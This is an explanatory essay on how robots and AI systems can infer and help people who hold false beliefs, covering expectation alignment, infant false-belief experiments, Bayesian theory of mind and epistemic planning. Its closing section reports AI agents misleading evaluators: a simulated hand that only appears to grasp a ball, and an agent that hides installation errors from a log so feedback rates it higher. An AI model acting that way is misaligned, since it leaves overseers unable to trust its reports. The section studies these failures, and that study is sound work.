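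With a threshold of 0.01, staying in the hall has a penalty of 0.02, because the robot misses both the stairs and the study. Going straight to the lift has a penalty of 0.91. The policy with the lowest penalty, about 0.011, enters the lift just often enough to give the study a frequency of 0.01. It fails at the stairs and the lift, so the robot correctly asks whether it needs to use the stairs and whether it needs to avoid the lift.

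If the user answers no to both, the program accepts any policy that gives the study a frequency of at least 0.01. A robot that goes there immediately gives it a frequency of 8.1, but a robot that hardly ever left the hall could also pass, because the program only counts failures. A practical version should choose, from the policies that pass, the one with the highest stated reward.

The user's answers are a more serious problem. Someone who thinks the lift is broken may well say, "Yes, avoid it, you'll get stuck." The robot would then treat the lift as forbidden and conclude that it can't deliver the parcel. The algorithm assumes that an answer reveals what the user wants, but this answer reflects the false belief that caused the problem. The robot would do better to ask, "If the lift worked, would you mind if I used it?", which has the same form as the question about water.

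The robot could also tell the user that the lift works. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) distinguishes clarifications, which correct the robot's beliefs about what the user values, from explanations, which correct the user's beliefs about the situation and the robot's actions. Here the robot may need to explain before it can get a useful clarification.

### Can one reward work in both models?

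Mechergui and Sreedharan prove in their first theorem that there may be no human-sufficient reward that also works in the robot's model. They conclude that looking for one true reward, as inverse reward design does, can be a mistake. Their proof uses the two-switch example, in which any reward that satisfies the designer has to favour pressing the left switch, which sounds the alarm.

This argument holds if only presses can be rewarded. That fits their description of the example, in which the robot can no longer act once it reaches an end state. But a reward for the open door itself works in both models, so the example doesn't prove the theorem if end states can be rewarded.

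The theorem is also true for an uninteresting reason. If the user expects the robot to be on the ladder at some point, every reward fails in the true model because the robot can't get there. In the more interesting case, the robot could meet the expectations in both models, but no single reward would lead it to do so.

This can't happen if there is one state to reach and any number to avoid. The designer can give the goal a reward of 1 and each forbidden state a penalty large enough to outweigh any reward from the goal. In either model, the best policy then reaches the goal without entering a forbidden state.

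The result returns with two required states. Suppose a robot has one biscuit for two children, Anna and Ben, and the user wants each child to have a chance of getting it. The robot has two buttons. The user believes that the left button tosses a coin and the right one gives the biscuit to Ben. In fact, the right button tosses the coin and the left one gives the biscuit to Anna. In each model, one button meets the expectations. Let l and r be the rewards for pressing left and right, and a and b the values of Anna or Ben getting the biscuit. The coin toss has to be the better choice in both models:

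Believed model: l + (a + b)/2 > r + b

True model: r + (a + b)/2 > l + a

Adding the two lines gives l + r + a + b > l + r + a + b, which is impossible. No combination of rewards for buttons and outcomes will work, so the theorem holds even when end states carry rewards. (A reward that depended on the button and the outcome *together* would escape the contradiction, but the paper's reward functions don't take that form.)

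A suitable reward may not exist even when the designer's beliefs are true. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) defines what it means for a reward to realise a task in a single environment, and proves that some tasks have no such reward. The biscuit example is different because each model, taken alone, has a reward that works.

### Five grid worlds

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested expectation alignment on five kinds of grid in which the robot had to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen states. The simulated user didn't know about a moving walkway, or was wrong about where obstacles or puddles were, which doors the robot could use, or which paths through a maze were open. They tested each kind of grid at four sizes, with five random versions of each size. The answers to the robot's questions came directly from the true expectation set.

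They compared the method with a simplified form of inverse reward design that skips the inference about possible rewards. This simpler version gives a high reward to every state that may be required and a negative reward to every state that may be forbidden, then finds the best policy, and it can't ask questions. The table shows averages for the smallest and largest grids.

| Domain | Grid | Questions asked by expectation alignment | Expectations broken by the baseline |
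|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 4 × 4 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 4 × 4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 6 |
| Four rooms | 5 × 5 | 1.4 | 1.42 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 1 |
| Puddle | 5 × 5 | 3 | 1.13 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 3 × 3 | 1.66 | 1 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 1.42 |

Expectation alignment never returns a policy that breaks an expectation if the believed model and the answers are correct. It took less than four minutes on average, even on the largest grids. A third method, which involves asking users about possible side effects, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

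The comparison shows that asking helps, but it is weak evidence about full inverse reward design. The baseline treats every candidate as a real wish, whereas the full method would remain uncertain. In the lift example, with rewards of 1 and −1, a robot using the full method would earn 10 by staying in the hall and 8.2 by delivering the parcel, so it would never leave the hall.

The tests don't illustrate the theorem either. They use a single goal and rewards on states, so one reward could have worked in both models whenever the robot could meet the expectations in both. The difficulty was that a user with false beliefs might not write that reward.

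The method also assumes that the robot knows how the user expects it to plan. If the user might have had a merely good policy in mind, the robot has to consider every state that *some* good policy visits or avoids, so both lists get longer and the robot asks more questions. It also assumes that the user and the robot divide the world into the same states. A user may group several of the robot's states together, but the method cannot represent something the user has never thought of, like Alice's lava.

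### When the robot isn't sure what the user believes

Both algorithms take the believed model as input. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a set of possible models. In the paper's example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and so expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre. They may have been looking forward to both but not mentioned them because they seemed unavoidable.

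Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every path to the goal passes through it. They assume that anything the user wants but hasn't mentioned is a bottleneck in the user's model. The robot finds the bottlenecks in each model the user might have and lists them all as candidates. This works even for an infinite set of models, because whether a state is a bottleneck depends only on which moves are possible, not on their exact probabilities.

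The robot then works out which candidates it can achieve together and plans its questions to keep the expected number low, treating "yes" and "no" as equally likely. Tulli and colleagues prove that it should begin with bottlenecks it can't reach at all, because it has to ask about them before it can be sure of success, and a "yes" ends the search immediately.

In tests on 4 × 4 grids, this strategy needed 2.0 to 3.3 questions, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for asking about every bottleneck. In three of the four environments on 8 × 8 grids, it needed about 3.2, compared with 11.6. It saved nothing in the fourth, which had few bottlenecks. Each configuration had only three trials, and no people took part. The savings also depend on the set of possible beliefs being fairly small. If the user might believe anything, almost any state could be a bottleneck, and the robot would have to ask about everything.

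Another approach uses the user's behaviour to decide what to ask them, without modelling their beliefs. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone showing a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop. If the cup is always upright but its distance from the laptop varies, the person may not care about the distance or may not have paid attention to it. The robot says it is uncertain about the distance and asks for more demonstrations.

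In their study, 12 people gave a robot arm extra demonstrations after it named the uncertain feature, after it showed them what it had learned, or with no guidance. Only naming the feature improved the learned reward on average (by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, against losses of 0.016 and 0.018; p < 0.001). The effect was small and the robot always named the right feature, but the result supports Mechergui and Sreedharan's view that people answer specific questions better than open ones. However, the method would miss Alice's mistake because she takes the bridge every time, so her demonstrations don't vary and the robot finds nothing to ask about.

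### Deciding whether a question is worth asking

Goal alignment is designed to ask as few questions as possible, but a robot may also have to decide whether one more question is worth the interruption. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) measures the robot's uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p(g) log p(g), where p(g) is the probability of goal g. The robot asks a question when its uncertainty outweighs the burden of interrupting, and it chooses the question expected to reduce that uncertainty most.

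*Value of Information* (2026) measures how much an answer would improve the robot's decision. The robot asks question q if

E[value of the best action after the answer] − value of the best action now > c

where c is the cost of asking.

These rules can lead to different questions. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the user wants the tea on a saucer and a 10% chance that they want it to climb the ladder. Asking about the saucer removes one bit of uncertainty, while asking about the ladder removes only 0.47. But if the robot can add a saucer with no extra effort and nobody would mind it, the answer won't change what it does. The ladder question can change its decision, because it would decline to make the tea if the user wanted it to climb. Say a satisfactory cup is worth 10, an unsatisfactory one −5, and declining 0. Making the tea without asking has an expected value of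 8.5. Asking first raises this to 9, so the question is worth asking if asking loses less than 0.5 in value. The check at the start of the goal-alignment algorithm similarly skips questions whose answers can't affect the plan.

Current AI models don't reliably reason this way. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) gave models the choice of acting or asking a question after a robot failure. Four models did no better on their own than always guessing the most common answer, but asking one question raised their final accuracy to between 70% and 81%. Yet the models asked about as often when the penalty for a question was 10 as when it was 1. Rewording the prompt raised the rate at which one model asked from 11% to 89%.

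*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) compares facts that would change a plan with "twins" that look just as important but wouldn't change it. Three models that regularly asked questions learned the relevant facts only 5 to 12 percentage points more often than the twins. This difference disappeared on the largest tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

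Sikes and Sreedharan tested language models on goal alignment using 500 planning problems. They hid some of the user's goals from the model and added false facts to the user's picture of the starting state, so that the user's plan was shorter than any that would work. The models received the user's plan, the user's picture and the correct one. None asked a question unless told to. In a second experiment, the researchers told them to ask, and another language model played the user. The table shows how often two of the models then identified all of the user's goals and no others.

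| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking the user questions helped Gemma a great deal in one domain and made little difference in the others. It made Qwen worse in four of the five domains. After asking, Qwen added goals the user didn't have in 36% of its answers, up from 11%. The simulated user was partly responsible for these results, because it sometimes listed the goals outright and sometimes gave false information, such as that the robot's goal list was complete. Both are also fairly small open models (Gemma has 26 billion parameters and Qwen 27 billion), so the strongest current models might do better. With any language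 model, an ordinary planning program can use the same files to calculate the user's expected end state without error, so the model would only have to ask which parts of it matter.

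## Helping someone who looks in the wrong place

The tea drinker's robot had a whole plan to interpret and could ask questions about it. A helper may have much less to go on, such as one action by someone who doesn't know it is a mistake. Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) put toddlers in this position in *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*. A man placed a toy caterpillar in one of two boxes. An assistant then moved it to the other box and locked both with wooden pins. The child had learned how to remove the pins, but the man didn't know about them.

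In the false-belief condition, the man was out of the room fetching his keys when the assistant moved the toy. In the true-belief condition, he watched the move and looked away only while the assistant locked the boxes. In both conditions, he then tugged at the lid of the now-empty box where he had first put the toy and sat back looking puzzled. The child could help by opening either box.

The man tugs at the box in the same way in both conditions, but his likely goal differs. If he didn't see the toy caterpillar being moved, he probably wants the toy, so the child should open the other box. If he saw the move, he can't expect to find the toy in the box he is tugging at, so he must want that box open for some other reason. The table shows how many children chose the box with the toy.

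| Age | The man missed the move | The man saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 20 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| 18 months | 18 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| 2½ years | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

The two conditions differed significantly at every age, although the 16-month-olds chose almost evenly when the man had seen the move. These figures cover only children who were willing to help. They exclude 18 children aged 18 months and 26 aged 16 months who never approached a box.

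A child who fetches the toy for the man who didn't see it being moved does what the translation agent did with the two switches. The child uses the man's belief to work out why he is tugging, then gets the toy from where it actually is.

### What the toddlers may have understood

The children may simply have noticed that the man didn't know where the toy was, without working out where he thought it was. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017), in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, repeated the false-belief condition with 94 infants of about 18 months, and 59 of them chose the box with the toy. That is more than chance would predict, but the researchers ran no true-belief condition for comparison. They also point out that the adult's ignorance alone could explain the result, because a child who sees an uninformed adult tugging at a box might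 conclude that the adult wants the toy, whichever box it is in.

In *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind*, Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues doubt that the children were thinking about knowledge at all. In the false-belief condition, the assistant sneakily moves the toy as a trick, which suggests that the toy belongs to the absent adult and that she will want it back. In the true-belief condition, the adult watches someone else take the toy and doesn't object, so she may seem to have lost interest. A child could respond to these cues without considering what the adult believes.

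Their own replication with 28 children was only partly successful. When the adult had missed the move, 13 of 14 children directed her to the toy, including two who first opened the empty box to show her it was empty. But when she had seen the move, 8 of 14 also chose the toy's box, compared with 7 of 37 in the original groups of 18-month-olds and 2½-year-olds.

They then added a third box, which had never held the toy. The adult missed the move as before, but came back and tugged at the third box. Children reasoning from her beliefs should have opened that box for her, because she knew she hadn't put the toy there. Of the 24 children who chose either that box or the toy's box, 18 chose the toy's box. By the researchers' calculation, random choice predicted this result about 1,300 times better than the belief account did. But that figure depends on what the belief account predicts, because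 a child might think the adult had forgotten which box she used, which would also be a false belief.

In *Calling for Careful Designs for the Evaluation of Interactive Behavioral Measures*, Buttelmann (2017) replied to an earlier objection about the trick by noting that 18-month-olds had passed two related tests that didn't use one. But independent attempts to repeat the box experiment had produced only partial replications or null results, according to *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, a survey by Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues. In one study with null results, 37% of infants passed the false-belief condition in the first experiment and 58% passed in the second, which placed the boxes slightly farther away, but neither rate was better than chance.

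A different task separates ignorance from false belief more clearly. An adult puts two unfamiliar objects in separate boxes and leaves, and someone swaps them. The adult returns, points at one box and asks for the "sefo" inside. A child who knows only that the adult missed the swap can't tell which object she means, but one who knows what she *believes* is in the box should bring the object that is now in the other box. Most of the 17-month-olds in the original study did. Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Actions do not speak louder than words*, tested 48 infants of the same age, twice as many as in each original experiment, and could not reproduce the result. Only adults showed evidence of understanding the false belief. The researchers think the task may underestimate children, since children's results on ordinary verbal tests suggested more understanding.

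The newest large study, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), recorded where 521 toddlers and 703 adults looked as they anticipated someone's next action, but it didn't involve helping. The adults' looks distinguished a person who knew something from one who didn't, but the toddlers' looks did not show the predicted difference.

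It is therefore unclear whether toddlers reason about false beliefs when they help. A robot doing the sefo task would still need to, because the person asks for "the one in this box" while mistaken about what the box contains. If the robot knew only that the person was uninformed, it would have to guess which object to bring.

### Working out a belief and a desire from a path

Adults seem able to infer beliefs and desires together, and researchers have modelled how. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, had people watch an animated student look for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. The student can see one spot from the start, but a building hides the other. In the most informative scenes, the student walks past the first truck, looks round the corner at the second, then turns back to the first. Viewers judged how much the student liked each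 kind of food and what the student had expected round the corner.

The model treats the student as someone who plans sensibly given a belief b and a desire d, and applies Bayes' rule to both at once:

P(b, d | path) ∝ P(path | b, d) · P(b) · P(d)

Suppose there are three possible trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. The student's favourite is worth 3, the second choice 2 and the last 1. Walking to the hidden spot round the corner subtracts 0.5, and so does walking back. The Korean truck is in plain view, and the observer thinks the student is equally likely to expect the Mexican or the Lebanese truck at the hidden spot. All six preference orders are equally likely at first, and the student is noisily rational with β = 3. The student walks to the hidden spot, finds the Lebanese truck, and returns to the Korean one.

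Turning back suggests the student prefers Korean food to Lebanese. But a student who liked Korean food best would have had no reason to walk on. Both choices make sense if the student likes Mexican food best and Korean second, and expected to find the Mexican truck. The table compares an observer who infers the student's belief with one who assumes the student knew which truck was there.

| Favourite food | Before the walk | Belief inferred | Belief assumed correct |
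|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | 33% | 80% | 33% |
| Korean | 33% | 19% | 60% |
| Lebanese | 33% | 1% | 7% |

The first observer also becomes 84% sure that the student expected the Mexican truck. A helper who knew where that truck had parked could send the student there, although the student never went near it. The second observer has to treat the walk round the corner as a random mistake and learns nothing about whether the student wants Mexican food.

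This inference works because the observer can see when the student's belief changes. The student acts on an expectation until they reach the corner and then on what is really there, so the two choices provide different evidence. A student who went straight to the Korean truck would be harder to interpret. They might like Korean food best, or think the Mexican truck hadn't come that day, just as Alice's bridge bonus could reflect either a preference or a false belief.

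Richardson, Baker and colleagues summarise the 2011 findings in *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*. They write that adults infer a person's beliefs and desires together from the path the person takes, and that the Bayesian framework explains these inferences well. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) extended the model in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* to also infer what the person has seen.

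*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to sentences about belief. In the experiment, 100 people watched a player move through mazes to reach one of four gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and some of the keys were hidden in boxes. The player knew what was in the boxes, but the viewers didn't. The viewers rated which gem the player wanted and how likely it was that the player believed, for example, that box 1 contained a blue key.

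In their model, a language model translates the sentence into a logical formula ψ. The Bayesian part then compares how well ψ and its negation explain the player's moves:

P(moves | ψ) / [P(moves | ψ) + P(moves | not ψ)]

Suppose the player needs a blue key and walks past box 1. If a player who believed the key was there would do this 5% of the time, and one who believed it wasn't would do so 60% of the time, the sentence "The player believes the blue key is in box 1" gets a rating of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.60), or about 8%. The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for beliefs and 0.93 for goals. For a simpler model, in which the player always moves closer to the gem whether or not a key is needed, neither correlation was above 0.19.

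These results show that people use someone's goals and plans to judge what that person believes, but Ying and colleagues don't test false beliefs. They assume that the player is always right, so learning what the player believes is the same as learning what is in the boxes.

### Answering a question built on a bad plan

Researchers in language processing worked on this problem long before these models. In *A Model of Plan Inference that Distinguishes between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (1986), Martha Pollack studied how a system should answer someone whose question depends on a plan that won't work. In one of the dialogues, a caller who wants to talk to Kathy asks for the hospital's phone number. The person answering says Kathy has already been discharged and gives her home number.

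The hospital's number would have answered the question but been useless to the caller. To give the better answer, the system has to infer that the caller plans to reach Kathy by phoning the hospital. Earlier systems looked for a chain of actions leading from the question to a goal, on the assumption that the caller and the system had the same information about which actions lead to which results. Such a system can't find the chain here, because it has the information that phoning the hospital won't reach Kathy.

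Pollack solved this by treating a person's plan as a set of that person's beliefs and intentions. The caller intends to phone the hospital, believes this is possible, and believes it will lead to a conversation with Kathy. The system can attribute these beliefs to the caller without treating them as true.

A helper still needs a way to guess what a mistaken person believes, since people could be wrong in countless ways. Pollack's method starts from a conditional rule the system knows, such as that phoning a place lets you talk to someone if that person is there, and assumes the caller thinks the condition is met. This limits the search to errors that are close to the truth. The method would handle Alice's river easily, because the robot knows that a ford can be crossed if the water is shallow and can suppose that she thinks it is deep. It would help less with someone whose picture of the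 world had a different structure.

The reply depends on where the error is. If the hospital's phones were out of order, the caller would need to know that the first step was impossible. In Kathy's case, the caller can phone the hospital but won't reach her there. The answer in the dialogue corrects this false belief and gives the caller what they need to reach her.

### Planning with other people's beliefs

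Pollack's system works out what to say about a plan that someone else has made. Epistemic planning lets an agent treat beliefs as something its own plan can use or change. *B*ᵢφ means that agent i believes φ, and φ can itself contain beliefs. If the toy is now in the pink box but the man thinks it is in the yellow one, then

B_man(toy in yellow) and B_child B_man(toy in yellow)

are both true. The second formula means that the child believes the man believes the toy is in the yellow box.

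A Kripke model is commonly used to give such formulas a precise meaning. It is a set of possible worlds with arrows showing which worlds each agent considers possible. An agent believes whatever is true in every world its arrows lead to. The example with the boxes needs only two worlds. The toy is in the pink box in world 1, the real one, and in the yellow box in world 2. The child's arrow from world 1 leads back to world 1, so the child correctly believes the toy is in the pink box. The man's arrow from world 1 leads to world 2, so he believes the toy is in the yellow box. If both agents' arrows from world 2 return to world 2, the man also thinks the child believes the toy is in the yellow box.

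*Towards Empathetic Planning* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2019) uses a logic that allows an agent's beliefs to be false, because the worlds the agent considers possible need not include the real one. Each agent's beliefs must still be consistent, and agents must know what they do and don't believe.

An action in this framework has a precondition and conditional effects, both of which can include beliefs. Moving the toy always changes its location, and also changes the man's belief if he is in the room. Telling him "It's in the pink box" changes only his belief. A sensing action, such as looking in a box, has two possible results, so a complete plan is a tree that branches on what the agent finds. The goal, which can be a physical fact, a belief or both, must hold at the end of every branch.

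Many planning programs can handle only ordinary facts. Muise and colleagues (2015) showed how to translate a restricted form of epistemic planning for such programs. The translation turns each belief into a fact that the planner can treat like any other, such as "man-believes-toy-in-yellow", and gives actions extra effects to keep these facts consistent. For example, when the child tells the man where the toy is, the action has to add "man-believes-toy-in-pink" and delete "man-believes-toy-in-yellow".

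The number of these facts grows quickly with each level of nesting. With three agents and ten ordinary facts, there are 60 statements of the form "i believes this fact" or "i believes its opposite", 240 about what one agent thinks another does or doesn't believe, and 960 at the next level. The translation therefore needs a fixed limit on how deeply beliefs can be nested. It also excludes "or" from beliefs, so it can't represent a man who believes that the toy is in one of two boxes but doesn't know which. Without such restrictions, the problem can become unsolvable. Bolander and Andersen proved in 2011 that no algorithm can always determine whether a multi-agent epistemic plan exists.

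Most helpers don't need to represent many layers of beliefs about beliefs. To fetch the toy, the child only needs to represent what the man believes. A robot whose own behaviour has to make sense to Alice must also represent what she believes about the robot, which adds one layer.

### Recognising a plan and improving on it

Planning programs can also infer goals. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, measure how well a goal explains someone's actions by comparing two costs:

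R = cost of the best plan for the goal / cost of the best plan for the goal that includes the observed actions

R is 1 if the actions are part of a best plan and lower if they are a detour. The probability of the actions given the goal is proportional to exp(R/τ), where a small τ means the person rarely takes detours.

Both plans should be computed using the actor's beliefs. *Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) includes those beliefs in the recognition problem. To see what difference this makes in the two-box example, suppose the man wants either the toy or the box he is tugging at, with equal initial probability, and τ = 0.1.

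If he saw the move, he knows he can get the toy in two steps, by opening the other box and taking the toy out. Opening the empty box first would make three steps, so R is 2/3 for getting the toy and 1 for opening the empty box. An observer should therefore be 97% sure that he wants the empty box open. If he missed the move, opening the empty box is the first step of his best plan for getting the toy, so R is 1 for both goals and the observer stays at 50%.

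So the man's false belief makes it possible that he wants the toy, but doesn't make that the more likely explanation. The observer needs other evidence, such as his excitement when he showed everyone the caterpillar. This complicates the dispute about the toddlers. Priewasser and colleagues offer the man's interest in the toy as an alternative to reasoning about beliefs, but a child who reasoned about his beliefs would also have to consider that interest.

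Once a helper knows the goal and the belief, it can look for a better plan than the person has. Shvo and McIlraith call this empathetic planning. Their example is a woman with agoraphobia who walks to work because she fears crowded buses. The helper knows of a bus on a similar route that is nearly empty, but she thinks it is always crowded. (The formula printed for this example has the two beliefs the wrong way round, with the helper thinking that the bus is crowded and the woman thinking that it isn't.)

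Suppose that walking takes 40 minutes and the bus takes 10. An ordinary planner that knew the facts would return the one-step plan of taking the bus. The woman wouldn't follow it, because she believes the bus is crowded and won't board a crowded bus. If the preconditions for boarding include her belief about crowding, an epistemic planner returns two steps: tell her that the bus is nearly empty, then have her take it. If telling her takes a minute, the plan still saves her 29 minutes compared with walking.

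The helper uses an operation called projection to find out what she could do without help. Projection removes the outer "she believes" from everything the helper thinks she believes, so "she believes the bus is crowded" becomes "the bus is crowded". The helper then plans as if the result were true. Shvo and McIlraith call a helper selectively task-empathetic if the best plans it finds this way are exactly the best plans she would find for herself. Such a helper can always offer her a plan at least as good as her own.

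Under the definition, the helper only needs to understand her well enough to reproduce her plans for this task, so it can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect those plans. But it usually can't check whether it meets the definition, because it has no direct access to her beliefs. Shvo and McIlraith also assume that the helper already has a good estimate of her preferences, which they represent as plan costs. A helper that underestimated her fear might rate a half-full bus as better than walking. They compared an empathetic agent with one that assumes others want what it would want, and report that the study showed potential benefits in a range of tasks. The study measured how empathetic and helpful participants thought the agent was, which is weaker evidence than measuring whether its plans served them better.

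### Three ways to help

Someone who discovers that another person has a false belief can achieve that person's goal for them, correct the belief, or follow a different plan and explain why it differs from the one the person expected.

The quickest way to help is often to reach the person's goal for them. The toddler who opens the right box gives the man his caterpillar without having to explain anything. This isn't disobedience, since the man never said which box to open. But the help depends on guessing his goal correctly, and it may leave the false belief in place. The man will see where the toy was, but if Alice's robot used the ford to deliver the parcel without telling her, she could go on thinking the ford was too deep and write her next reward based on that belief.

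Correcting someone's false belief requires less guessing about their goal. If the child says that the toy is in the other box, the man can go there if he wants the toy or keep tugging if he wants the empty box. His next action is also easier to interpret, because he now knows what the child knows. One girl in Buttelmann and colleagues' study told the man, unprompted, where the toy was as soon as he came in. When he tugged at the empty box anyway, she opened it for him. The researchers excluded her from the analysis because she had in effect put herself in the true-belief condition, where opening that box was the correct response.

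Other children combined the two kinds of help. Seven of the 2½-year-olds in the false-belief condition tried to tell the man where the toy was, compared with one in the true-belief condition. In *18-month-olds predict specific action mistakes through attribution of false belief, not ignorance*, Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012) studied this behaviour by testing whether infants would warn an adult about one of two locations depending on where she believed her toy was.

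Suppose that fetching the toy is worth 1 if the man wants it and 0 if he doesn't. Correcting him first and then helping always gets the right result, but the delay lowers its value to 0.8. The child should correct him first unless it is more than 80% sure that he wants the toy. This assumes that he believes the correction. A person who doubts it will keep acting on the old belief, and a helper that assumes they accepted it will misread their actions. *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2022) uses epistemic planning to find actions as well as messages that would resolve such a disagreement. A robot might drive into the ford and stop where Alice can see that the water barely covers its wheels.

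The robot's own plan may also look wrong to the person watching. Model reconciliation, introduced by Chakraborti and colleagues in 2017, treats an explanation as a set of changes to the human's model. The robot looks for the smallest set that would make its plan one of the best available in the revised model, so it only has to correct the errors that make the plan look bad.

Say the ford takes five minutes and the bridge takes twelve. Alice thinks the ford is too deep and that any splash would ruin the robot's motor, and she doesn't know that the bridge has new railings. The robot should tell her that the ford is shallow and that the motor is waterproof. Either fact alone would leave her preferring the bridge, and the railings don't affect the choice. To work out which facts to tell her, the robot may have to test many combinations of corrections and solve a planning problem for each one.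 Ten differences between her model and the robot's give 1,024 combinations.

The shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose mud beyond the ford would add ten minutes, but a track avoids it, and Alice knows about neither. She accepts the ford after hearing the two facts in the shortest explanation. If someone then mentions the mud, she will think the ford route takes fifteen minutes, and the robot's choice will look wrong again until she hears about the track. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer explanation that no further true fact can undermine.

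A robot could try to avoid explanations by choosing behaviour that makes its goal obvious, an approach called legible planning. Persiani and Hellström point out that the robot must judge how obvious its goal is using the observer's model of the robot, which may be wrong. Their method assumes that every plan the robot considers has a valid counterpart in that model. Alice thinks driving through the ford is impossible, so a plan to do so has no valid counterpart in her model. Persiani and Hellström leave such cases to model reconciliation.

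The timing of the explanation matters too. Model reconciliation takes the robot's goal as given and focuses on the person's beliefs about the world. But the robot may have misunderstood what Alice wants, and then even a convincing explanation about the ford is too late if it comes after the delivery. If the robot explains before setting off, she can reply that she knows the ford is shallow and wants the robot to stay dry.

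## Evaluators who misread what an AI system did

Alice had a false belief about the river, but an evaluator can also understand the environment and be wrong about what the robot did in it. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people used RLHF to train simulated robots, including a hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball, where it only looked as if it was grasping, and the evaluators approved.

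Suppose a grasp is worth 3 to an evaluator and anything else is worth 0, and she is 90% sure that a clip shows a grasp. She then values the clip at 2.7. The learning algorithm has access to the positions of the hand and the ball in the simulator, which show that the hand is empty. If it assumes she saw this too, it assigns 2.7 to holding an empty hand in front of the camera, and the robot will keep doing that. If it instead accounts for what she believed she was watching, it divides 2.7 by 0.9 and infers that a grasp is worth 3 and an empty hand is worth 0, so the robot has to pick up the ball to get any reward.

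The translation agent interpreted the two switches in the same way, but the false belief in that case was about what an action would do. Here the learner needs information about what the evaluator thought had happened and how sure she was.

### Training on appearances

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when people give feedback on behaviour they can only partly see. Let h be the full sequence of states, o the part that the evaluator observes, and b(h | o) the probability she gives to h after observing o. If G(h) is the total reward of h by her own standards, the behaviour looks to her as if it is worth

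G_seen(o) = Σ b(h | o) · G(h)

The evaluator is noisily rational, so she more often prefers the behaviour with the higher G_seen. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything. It therefore treats G_seen as the true value of h and trains the agent to do whatever looks best to her.

In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install the CUDA package, which needs those drivers. The evaluator reads only the log. The agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log, which makes a failed installation look the same as no attempt. The drivers are worth 1 and CUDA is worth 10. A failure that appears in the log subtracts 5, and a hidden one subtracts 6 because the evaluator dislikes concealment. CUDA installs successfully half the time.

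Suppose the log mentions only the drivers, and the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth −5). She then estimates the outcome's value at −2. Leaving the failure visible is worth −4, so hiding it makes the outcome look better by 2 when it is really worse by 1.

| What the agent does | True value | Value as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
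| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The evaluator wants the agent to log its errors, but her feedback trains it to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the agent looks better to the evaluator than the best policy would, and she overestimates its performance by more. Their definition does not require the agent to intend to deceive her.

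A more suspicious evaluator would fix this case. Once she thinks that a hidden failure is more than 5/6 likely, the short log looks worse to her than an honest error message, and training favours logging. But suspicion causes a different failure when CUDA is hard to install. Suppose an attempt succeeds only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4 and a logged attempt at −2.5, which is the attempt's true value. Training therefore produces an agent that attempts the installation, despite the low chance of success, to show that it isn't hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: the agent gives up value so that the evaluator underestimates its performance less. They compare it to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how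 much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

If CUDA's chance of success is above zero but below one third, standard training never produces a policy that stops, whatever the level of suspicion. More generally, Lang and colleagues prove a result for cases where a given state always produces the same observation. If a policy looks best but isn't, then compared with a truly best policy that doesn't also look best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

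An evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly about the environment would avoid this problem, because her overestimates and underestimates would cancel out on average. For example, if she knew that this agent always hid its failures, she would value each short log at −5, and hiding errors would appear to be worth 3, its true value. But training keeps changing the agent, and an evaluator who knew its policy that well would have little need for the log.

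### Evidence from language models

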